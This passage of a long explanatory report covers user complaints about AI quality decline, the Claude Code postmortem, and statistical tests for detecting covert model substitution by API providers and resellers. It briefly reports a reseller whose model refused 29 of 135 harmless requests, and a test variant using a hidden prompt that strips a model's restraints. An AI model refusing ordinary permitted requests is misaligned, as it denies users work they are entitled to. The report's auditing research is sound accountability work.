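Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived. Among first votes on the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. They may have used better models elsewhere before they found the site. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, so their standards seem to have risen slowly.

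Models improved a lot over those months. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

The data are limited because the log contains labels, such as the prompt's language and difficulty, but no prompts or answers. These labels explain about 2% of the variation in votes, so the prompts may have changed in ways the labels don't capture. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if the unrecorded features influenced the trend in the same proportion as the recorded ones, prompts as a whole would have to explain about 23% of the variation to remove the trend. That would be a lot for votes this noisy, but nobody can rule it out without the text. The best test uses repeated prompts, and there the rise was similar (1.61 points) but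 not statistically significant.

A "voter" is also a network address, which several people can share. The typical pair was on the site for only 2.1 months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping spans. The few pairs with votes over at least six months rose more slowly, at 1.10 points a month. Because models improved almost linearly over time, the data cannot separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same period.

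Even so, this is the best evidence here that complaints can grow while the product stays the same. A provider that counts unhappy ratings should expect the count to rise gradually. It can correct for this by having users rate a few frozen models alongside the product. If unhappy ratings rise by six points in a season for the product and by five for the frozen models, only one point of the product's rise needs a technical explanation.

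Slow drift cannot explain an overnight jump, but the arrival of a new model or a change in traffic can. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs jumped by 5 points around the time GPT-4o first appeared there in May 2024. The largest jump coincided with a surge of traffic in August 2024, which presumably brought in different people or different questions.

### Complaints that had a cause

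In 2023 there was an early dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Chen, Zheng and Zhu, the versions behaved very differently on several tasks, which showed that a service could change a great deal in three months under the same name. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. For example, if a model starts adding explanations around its code, a program that expects only code will break, even if the code is as good as before.

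An experiment on GPT-3.5, the cheaper model of the time, supports both sides. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) asked several versions of the model to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. Two of the versions were the March and June 2023 snapshots behind the alias gpt-3.5-turbo, so a developer who used the alias moved from one to the other without doing anything. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

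| Prompt | 1,000 web comments | 174 discussions on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | −9.6 | +1.2 |
| Short instruction, placed after the text | +0.2 | +6.3 |
| Detailed instruction | +1.3 | −1.2 |
| Short instruction with two examples | +4.1 | −4.0 |

Two developers could truthfully have given opposite reports of the same update on web comments: one using the short instruction would have found the model much worse, while one who had added two examples would have found it better. The GitHub figures rest on few cases (4 points is seven discussions), but the first column alone is enough to show this.

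The June version could still recognize toxic comments. With the detailed instruction, which explained what counted as toxic, it was right 92.8% of the time, slightly more often than the March version. Only 41 of the 1,000 web comments were toxic, so at least 288 of the 329 mistakes it made with the short instruction were on harmless comments. It probably labelled comments toxic more readily than the March version unless the prompt explained what counted as toxic. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction. But a complaint of decline from a website that used the short instruction would also have been fair, because the site would have mislabelled many more harmless comments until someone rewrote the prompt.

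Updates that help on average also leave some users worse off. Ma and colleagues compared every pair of the five GPT-3.5 models they tested and found that 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong after an update. In 88% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one right answer still became wrong. Someone who relied on those answers would be correct that the model had got worse for them.

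The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had clearer causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the tool.

| Change | Active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less thorough work |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices; usage limits probably ran out faster |
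| New instructions limited text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one of Anthropic's coding evaluations |

Users were right that Claude Code had got worse. Some suspected a weaker model, but Anthropic had not swapped the models, and developers who used them through the API were unaffected. Willison (2026), who had noted the year before that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, concluded that these were "grounded in real problems".

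Anthropic disclosed the three changes to different degrees. It explained the lower effort level in a message inside Claude Code and later added notices about how to raise it, but most users stayed on medium. The bug was unplanned, so Anthropic gave no notice of it. The length limits were part of the hidden system prompt. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* objected that Anthropic had changed that prompt after publishing test results obtained with an older one.

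The complaints looked inconsistent because each change affected different people at different times. For example, the bug could have affected someone every day if they came back to a session after lunch, but it would never have affected someone who kept one session going all day. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation in feedback, much as had happened with its misrouted requests in 2025. Its tests and its staff's everyday use did not reproduce the problems. Many employees used a different build of the program, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Weeks of tests showed no harm from the length limits before a broader set of tests revealed the 3% drop.

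Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). It then said it had made changes to speed up Claude Code and reduce token use, and had listed them in its public changelog. It published the full account on 23 April. By then some customers had cancelled, and several said the company had "gaslit" them.

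Many also believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and rationing it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the faults in Claude Code had specific technical causes. Both statements can be true, and the dispute is partly over what counts as rationing, since lower effort and shorter replies both reduce computation. Anthropic said it lowered the effort because long waits had made the program appear frozen. It also gave speed as its reason for clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, the change that contained the bug, but a commenter on Hacker News suspected that this was an excuse for saving money. The postmortem can't establish whether saving computation was a motive for these changes.

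It also leaves some complaints unexplained. For people who had installed the fix, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, so any decline they saw then needs another explanation. After the postmortem, one user still found Claude Code barely usable "in the past couple of days", although Anthropic dates the last repair to 20 April. That user may have met an undiscovered fault, or may have been expecting trouble by then.

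One complaint on Reddit bears more directly on substitution. Users reported that Claude Code hands parts of a job to Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this is visible only in detailed logs. One user said that a person at the keyboard can correct a poor result, but in an automated process nobody may notice it until several steps later. The postmortem does not address this complaint.

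Users' evidence varied in quality. A rating or an angry post could not identify a specific change in behaviour, but Stella Laurenzo's analysis of her own sessions did. She examined 6,852 of her session files, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file), and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to making changes straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that the postmortem does not confirm everything in her report but that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found.

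Other numbers from the same weeks are harder to use. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan's article does not explain how the team combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks into one figure. As a sign of the decline, the article also cites tests by the company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is almost no evidence of whether Claude Code got worse in March.

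### Complaints after new releases

For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025. They used language models to identify which AI model each post was about and whether it was positive, neutral or negative. Then they compared equal periods before and after each release.

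| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts | What the growing topics were about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points | Programming with Claude Code |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points | Removed features, forced upgrades, perceived decline |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 points | +8.0 points | Unmet expectations, unreliability, Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points | Errors, downtime, censorship |

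DeepSeek R1 had the worst reception in the study, mainly because more people wanted to use it than the service could handle. Posts about DeepSeek that met the study's criteria rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, and many came from people who could not get access. Counting complaints would have been misleading here because there were about 19 times as many posts, and the complaints were often about access rather than the quality of the answers.

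The posts about GPT-5 mix several complaints. Some people missed GPT-4o, as in the protests over ChatGPT's emotional routing, and others found that their writing or programming routines no longer worked. The router had also failed on launch day. Perceived decline became a more common topic, but the study's before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the faulty router, the new model and the loss of the old one.

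Claude 4.1 was the only Claude release with a clearly worse reception, with negative posts rising by 6.4 points. It came out in August 2025, and the following weeks overlapped with server faults that Anthropic later admitted. Those faults may explain part of the shift, but an observer who knew only the Reddit figures might well have blamed the new model.

The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% to 46% between late 2022 and late 2025, but the share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. Rising standards alone would have made opinion worse for every company. The fall is consistent with the Chatbot Arena votes, because those concerned models that did not change, whereas Anthropic kept releasing new ones. It shows that opinion can improve when people think a product has improved faster than their expectations have risen.

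*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum for ChatGPT. From January 2023 to November 2025, the share of help requests about ChatGPT not working as expected grew from 17% to 32%, while the share about how to use it fell from 61% to 26%. Dai and colleagues conclude that users had formed firmer expectations, which ChatGPT could then fail to meet.

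A simpler possibility is that people stop asking how to use a product once they know, so every other kind of request becomes a larger share of the total. If the two categories don't overlap, posts about ChatGPT not working made up 44% of requests other than how-to questions in 2023 (17 out of 39) and 43% in 2025 (32 out of 74). On that reading, complaints became a larger share of all requests only because there were fewer beginners' questions.

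Both studies describe Reddit posters, who tend to be more technical or more engaged than the average user. Someone who gets an ordinary good answer has little reason to post about it. Posts are therefore better evidence of what users are unhappy about than of how many are unhappy.

### How much a surge of complaints is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these findings. Suppose that a service has a real fault in 5% of weeks. Complaints surge in 60% of the weeks with a fault and in 15% of the weeks without one, because of new releases, viral posts or a rush of new users. These figures are invented. Over 2,000 weeks:

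| | Surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No fault | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
| Total | 345 | 1,655 | 2,000 |

Of the 345 weeks with a surge, 60 (about 17%) have a real fault. A surge more than triples the probability of a fault, but five out of six surges are false alarms. In a week without a surge, the probability falls to 2.4%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

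odds after the evidence = odds before × *L*

Here *L* is how many times more likely the evidence is with a fault than without one. For the surge, *L* is 60/15 = 4, so the odds of a fault rise from 1:19 to 4:19, which is again a probability of about 17%.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the provider has just changed its software, 30% might be a better guess than 5%, and the same surge would raise it to 63%. Even 17% is a good reason for a company to check its own servers, but it doesn't justify telling customers that they are imagining things or accusing the company of fraud.

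A surge in complaints is also weaker evidence of a fault that affects few people. If the fault raises the chance of a surge only from 15% to 16%, seeing a surge raises the probability of a fault from 5% to just 5.3%. Partial substitution in a small share of requests could easily have an effect this small. And if users' rising standards or a growing audience double the rate of surges in normal weeks to 30%, the probability of a fault after a surge falls from the original 17% to under 10%. A company that keeps the same alarm threshold for years will get more and more false alarms.

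These probabilities are for a fault of any kind. The probability of substitution is lower, because some real faults, such as the three in Claude Code, don't involve a different model. If a third of real faults involved one, the 17% probability of a fault would mean about a 6% probability of substitution.

A large number of complaints is weaker evidence than people tend to think, because the complaints may not be independent. If two groups of users who don't read each other's forums both report a decline, and *L* is 4 for each, their reports together raise the probability from 5% to 46%. If the second group is only repeating what it read in the first group's thread, the probability stays near 17%. Thousands of posts based on the same screenshot can therefore provide little more evidence than a single post.

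A user's claim that the model has changed, without further details, may not be evidence that it has. In the face-recognition experiment, people said the model had changed in 57% of cases when it had and 62% when it hadn't. That makes *L* about 0.92, which would lower a 5% probability of a change to 4.6%. Chatbot users may do better than this, but a complaint needs details to be useful evidence.

A sudden start to complaints is useful evidence, because users' standards rise over months and cannot explain why a program that worked on Monday fails for many people on Tuesday. The date is more useful still if it matches a new software version or a change in the provider's notes. But a new competitor or a wave of visitors can also make opinion drop quickly, as the jumps on Chatbot Arena show, so it helps to check whether people became unhappy with other models on the same day.

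Logs are better evidence than memories because they record events before anyone is looking for a decline, but their value depends on what they contain. The log in Codex recorded the name GPT-5.2, which showed directly that a different model was in use. Laurenzo's files showed a change in how Claude worked but not its cause. A log of model names alone would not have revealed either the Claude Code faults or Anthropic's misrouted requests.

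Someone who has saved a prompt and its old answers can send the prompt again and compare. A single different answer means little, but 20 runs before and 20 after can reveal a real difference. Suppose such a test is ten times as likely to show a decline when there is a fault as when there isn't. Combined with the surge, a test that shows a decline raises the probability of a fault from 17% to 68%, provided the person didn't choose the prompt because it had just failed. Testing several prompts is safer than testing one, since the GPT-3.5 update made one prompt worse and others better. Anthropic said users helped it find the faults in Claude Code by sending feedback through the tool or posting specific, reproducible examples.

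It also helps to know what the people complaining have in common, such as an app, a software version, a region or a subscription. If a platform has 20% of a model's users, the probability that it would account for at least eight of ten independent complaints by chance is about 1 in 13,000. The 20% must be the platform's share of the people who could have complained in that particular place, because a forum for Claude Code will always be full of Claude Code users. A direct comparison avoids this problem. In March 2026, a developer could have given the same task to the same Claude model through Claude Code and through the API, with the effort set to high in both, and found that only a resumed Claude Code session kept losing track. That result would have pointed to the tool rather than the model.

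## Testing from outside which model is answering

A customer who doubts that a service runs the model it names can send it many prompts and compare the answers with those the named model would give. A single unexpected answer proves little, so the customer has to compare distributions, or how often each possible answer comes up.

Let P₀ be the distribution of answers from the named model and P₁ the distribution from a substitute. If the service sends a share ρ of its requests to the substitute, the customer gets answers from a mixture:

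P = (1 − ρ)P₀ + ρP₁

The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that ρ is zero and looks for evidence against it. Its *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags a service that runs the named model, and its *power* is the probability that it flags one that doesn't. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate at 5% or 1%, then try to maximize power with few queries. A power figure applies only to a particular substitute, value of ρ and number of queries.

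The power and the false-alarm rate together determine how strong the evidence from a test is. In the odds rule for complaints, *L* for a flag is the power divided by the false-alarm rate. With a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, *L* is 16, so a flag raises a 5% probability of substitution to 46%. If the test raises no flag, the probability falls to about 1%. The test provides much better evidence than a surge of complaints, but someone who runs it on hundreds of honest services will still flag some of them.

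Testers ask three different questions, and each requires something different to compare the answers with.

| Question | What the tester compares the answers with | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the named model? | A trusted copy of the named model | Two-sample test, rank test, API-TAIL |
| Has the service changed since last week? | The service's own earlier answers | Border inputs |
| Which model is it? | Profiles of many known models | Fingerprinting |

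Tests for change can all miss a wrong model that a service has run since its first day, and they may give a false alarm when a service replaces its graphics chips but keeps the same model. A tester can also establish that the answers don't come from the named model without identifying their actual source.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The first question is easiest to answer for an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the weights. Several companies host the same open-weight models and sell access to them, and a tester can run a trusted copy for comparison. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed the method against which later tests usually compare themselves. It has five steps:

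1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues took 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count *k*.
4. Average *k* over pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs, and combine the three averages with the formula below.
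5. Draw both sets from the trusted copy 1,000 times to see how large the result gets by chance. Flag the service if its result is larger than 95% of these.

The result is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD²:

MMD² = E[*k*(copy, copy)] + E[*k*(service, service)] − 2E[*k*(copy, service)]

E is the average. If both sets come from the same model, mixed pairs agree as often as the others, so the result is close to zero.

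Suppose every answer is a single word. The named model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, and a substitute answers "red" 30% of the time and "blue" 70%. Two answers from the named model match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two from the substitute match 58% of the time, and one from each match 38% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.50.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models with one of three levels of quantization or a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognize its models' text later. With 250 answers each from the original and altered models, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a change, was 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32 to 16 bits per weight, which many hosts consider normal. The test also detected a single round of extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time,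 even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Complete replacement was easier to catch. Power was 100% for every pair of models except some within Meta's Llama family, where it was about 75%. Gao and colleagues got these results with a harder version of the test, which compares characters because different models split text into different tokens.

They then audited 31 *endpoints* from nine companies in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one Llama model as offered by one company. Since 32-bit and 16-bit weights are both common, the test flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

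It flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded that company. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider learned of the results before publication.

A flagged company was not necessarily running a different model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied. When asked three times to continue a sentence about a book of film interviews, it gave the same publisher and year each time, while Meta's weights produced three different continuations. A lower temperature than the tester had requested could cause this, and so could several other settings. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that changes the answers.

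*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to the tools an AI agent chooses, such as searching the web or opening a file, instead of to text. There are few tools to choose from, so exact matches are common and the comparison is simple. Two models that write alike could still choose different tools.

### Ranking one answer at a time

Few ordinary users send the same question ten times, so a provider could recognize a test that does this and treat it differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so the test looks like normal traffic.

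For each prompt, the tester also draws 100 answers from the trusted copy. The tester scores every answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stood, so an answer made of expected words scores low. The tester then ranks the service's answer among the 100. If it scores higher than 97 of them, its rank is 0.97. A random draw breaks ties.

If the service runs the named model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, the ranks should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how uneven they are:

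ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th smallest rank. If too many answers rank near 1, ω² grows, and the tester flags the service if ω² exceeds a certain value.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over all shares. A perfect test would score close to 1. Both methods in the table used 100 queries to the service.

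| What the service secretly runs | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with 4-bit weights | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B with 4-bit weights | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B with 4-bit weights | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B with 8-bit weights | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden prompt that removes its restraints | 0.895 | 0.802 |

Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights in Mistral, but both were good at detecting the hidden prompt, even though it left the weights unchanged. A test's power therefore depends on how much the text changes, which is a poor guide to whether the service has swapped the model.

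On live services, both tests flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita. The MMD test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test flagged the model only 21% of the time.

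### Why a small share is hard to detect

A provider that substitutes only some of its requests saves less money but is much harder to catch. In the example with colours, a service with ρ = 0.1 answers "red" 75% of the time instead of 80%. MMD² is then 0.005, a hundredth of what it was under full replacement. In general:

MMD²(P₀, P) = ρ² × MMD²(P₀, P₁)

When a fraction ρ of answers comes from a substitute model, the distribution of answers differs from the named model's by ρ(P₁ − P₀), so MMD² scales with ρ². Replacing 10% of answers therefore produces a signal a hundredth as large as replacing all of them. The MMD² that arises by chance only halves when the number of samples doubles, so detecting the smaller signal takes roughly 100 times as many samples. If 250 answers are enough to detect full replacement, a 10% mixture takes about 25,000.

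Partial substitution would be far easier to find if testers could tell with certainty from a single answer which model wrote it. They would then need only one answer from the substitute, and the chance of getting at least one in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ, where ρ is the probability that a query goes to the substitute.

| Share substituted (ρ) | Queries for a 95% chance of one marked answer | Samples for the MMD test |
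|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 250 |
| 25% | 11 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,500,000 |

The first kind of test needs a number of queries roughly proportional to 1/ρ, and the second a number proportional to 1/ρ². The 1/ρ² scaling is also why Anthropic's misrouted requests were so hard to find by watching average quality.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test can lose its statistical power when only some of the answers are substituted. The experiment mixed answers from two large Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models. When the 8-bit version wrote 20% of the answers, the MMD test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that made no substitutions.

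Testers could check single answers if the provider shared the *seed*, the number that determines the model's random choices. A trusted copy of the model given the same seed should then pick almost the same words. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this method with the MMD and rank tests, which only check whether the answers fit the reference distribution. The method requires the provider's cooperation, at least when the model picks its words at random.

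### Counting the odd answers

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies (2026) looked for something close to an identifying mark in the text alone. Their method also allows for the different ways honest services run the same model, which the earlier tests largely leave aside. One host may use a higher temperature, another may discourage repeated words, and a third may add its own system prompt, usually without documenting it. The method therefore tests a *composite* null hypothesis, that the service runs the named model under some ordinary configuration.

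The tester sends 200 different prompts and runs the named model locally over the answers. For each token, the model gives a *surprisal*, which is high if the model considered the token unlikely. Let *s*ₜ be the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ the surprisal that the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² the variance. The score of a whole answer is:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

A typical answer from the named model scores around 0. The tester then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to 0. This removes differences that affect every answer, such as a host's choice of temperature, but leaves individual answers that look odd at any temperature. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3.

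If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one in four honest batches of 200 would contain such an answer, but real text produces more of them. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the named model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and, for each one, found the count that honest batches exceeded at most 5% of the time. They used the largest of these counts, which was between 5 and 8 depending on the model and type of request.

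The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the genuine Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two open-weight models. The table shows the power to detect various substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 queries. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long answers had up to 400.

| Substitute | Answers | ρ = 5% | ρ = 10% | ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
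| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | Short | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | Short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| The same | Long | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform | Long | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Power drops so fast because the limit for short answers was 7 odd ones out of 200. At ρ = 10%, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and at least 8 of them must look odd to raise a flag if none of the others do. At ρ = 5%, only about 10 come from the substitute, and 8 of them must still look odd. A model from another company writes enough odd answers to raise a flag, but the previous release of the same model often doesn't.

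The last two rows cover the same substitute model on two platforms, with very different results, so some of the test's power in the fourth row may come from how the outside host ran the older model. A provider that replaced a model with its immediate predecessor, perhaps the most likely substitution, could still go undetected by this test.

Mei and colleagues also tried the rank test and the MMD test on short answers, adapted to the same composite null hypothesis. With 200 queries, both had zero power against 10% substitution. This is consistent with the earlier results, because those tests treated a different temperature or system prompt as a deviation. Allowing for such legitimate variation raises the detection threshold, so a small share of substituted answers no longer reaches it.

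A test that allows for too little honest variation can flag honest providers. When Mei and colleagues left penalties for repeated words out of their configurations, they flagged the endpoint of Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits with short answers. Even their full method flagged one host in 79% to 99% of audits because the host added its own system prompt, which it had documented.

An audit of 200 queries cost under 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. Mei and colleagues created the dishonest services themselves by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers they generated from the named model, so the method has not yet detected substitution by a real provider.

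### Detecting a change

Monitoring a service for change doesn't require a trusted copy, but it has to be cheap because the tester repeats it constantly. Chauvin and colleagues used the near-ties between tokens they had found on most commercial services. At a temperature of zero, which turns off the random choice of words, both tokens in a near-tie can still appear if the tester repeats the prompt. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and then only one token appears.

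To use the method, called B3IT, the tester first sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts *border inputs*. The tester records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Later, the tester sends those five prompts again, three times each, and compares how often each token appears in the old and new answers.

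The tester needs several prompts because three answers to each one are very few. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same one three times in a row. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about 0.1%.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on slightly altered versions of nine open-weight models. They measured accuracy as the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. B3IT reached 0.9 for $2.20 a year, with hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The MMD test, at a temperature of zero, reached 0.61 for about the same cost and 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT still reached 0.87 when the only change was one extra training step.

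They then watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which records that the company redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, so those two hosts may have done something similar. The remaining five have no public explanation and could be due to new models, new compression or new chips.

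Chauvin and colleagues designed the method for changes that affect every request. If a substitute model answers 10% of requests, 15 queries have a 79% chance of reaching it at least once. But a single answer from it moves the average difference in token frequencies by at most 0.07, and the researchers looked for a lasting rise above 0.5.

### Naming the model

To find out which model is answering, a tester compares the answers with profiles of known models, a method called *fingerprinting*. It works well for distinguishing between different companies' models. In earlier research that Cai and colleagues cite, a program trained on samples of text recognized the source about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% of the time for a larger and a smaller model from the same series. But when Cai and colleagues trained such programs to tell four models from their compressed versions,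 accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

The distances that Gao and colleagues measured also indicate that models from one family write more like each other than models of the same size do. A fingerprint can match only models that the tester has profiled, so the closest match may be wrong if the service runs a different one.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) fingerprinted "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models. One advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model that is cheap to run. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini and apparently served a model from the Qwen2.5 series. One service charged a premium for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

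Asking a model to identify itself works much less well. Cai and colleagues found that the answers usually included only the model's family and developer. Answers about size or compression were correct less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could change even the model name given in the answer.

### Resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. A reseller passes the customer's request on to another service, and the customer can't see which one. The researchers used the official APIs as the reference because nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic has the weights of these models.

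The researchers looked for questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models get wrong. The cheaper models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-4.5-Flash. From 96 candidates on recent events, exact knowledge and difficult tasks, the researchers picked 25 questions for each of the two official models. They then asked each reseller every question five times, which gave up to 125 answers per model to compare with 125 official ones.

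Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from the cheaper models to find out what the test could detect. The table shows how often the test flagged each mixture.

| Named model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% |
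| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% |

The high rates for Claude Opus 5 are possible because a wrong answer is a strong sign of substitution. The official model was right about 99% of the time in most collections, so it made one or two mistakes in 125 answers. If a tenth of the answers came from a model that always failed, there would be about 12 more mistakes. GPT-6 Luna answers too many of the questions correctly for this to work against Astra. The real rates are probably lower, because Wu and colleagues used the same sample answers to choose the questions and to build the mixtures.

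Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The sample was also not random, and they enlarged it after a pilot with low-price services. A low price is a reason for suspicion, but price alone doesn't reliably predict which resellers will be flagged.

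The largest gaps are hard to dismiss. One reseller's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API, and another's answered 42%, compared with 99%. At the other extreme, a reseller of Astra was flagged for a gap of less than six points, but the flag disappeared when Wu and colleagues applied a stricter correction for the number of tests.

They repeated the measurements 11 to 18 days later for 35 pairs of a reseller and a model. Nine pairs were flagged both times, five only the first time, two only the second, and 19 neither time. Three of the five flags that disappeared were based on gaps of under nine points, which ordinary variation could explain. But one reseller's gap for Astra fell from 24 points to 3, while its Opus 5 stayed as bad as before.

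The clearest sign of partial substitution came from a reseller that charged the official price. It passed the first round, but in the second its "Astra" scored 25 points below the official one. Some answers described the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature or Super Bowl LX as still to come, while other answers to the same questions were correct. A customer would see this pattern if some requests went to a model with older training data.

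Causes other than substitution can produce the same flags. One reseller apparently put its customers' requests inside the instructions of a programming tool, which may have lowered the score of a genuine Opus 5. Another refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, and its gap disappeared when Wu and colleagues left out the refusals. In a pilot, Opus 5 went from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 after they removed an instruction about refusing. So they describe the flagged services as inconsistent with the official API and don't accuse anyone of substitution. They also keep the resellers anonymous.

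For identical requests, five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. For one question to Astra, the official API counted 36 tokens and three resellers counted about 4,400. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain the difference. At the one reseller where Wu and colleagues could check the balance, the customer paid for the extra tokens. All five resellers were also flagged for worse answers in both rounds. A customer can check token counts with a single request, which takes far less work than a statistical test.

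### Where tests of text alone fail

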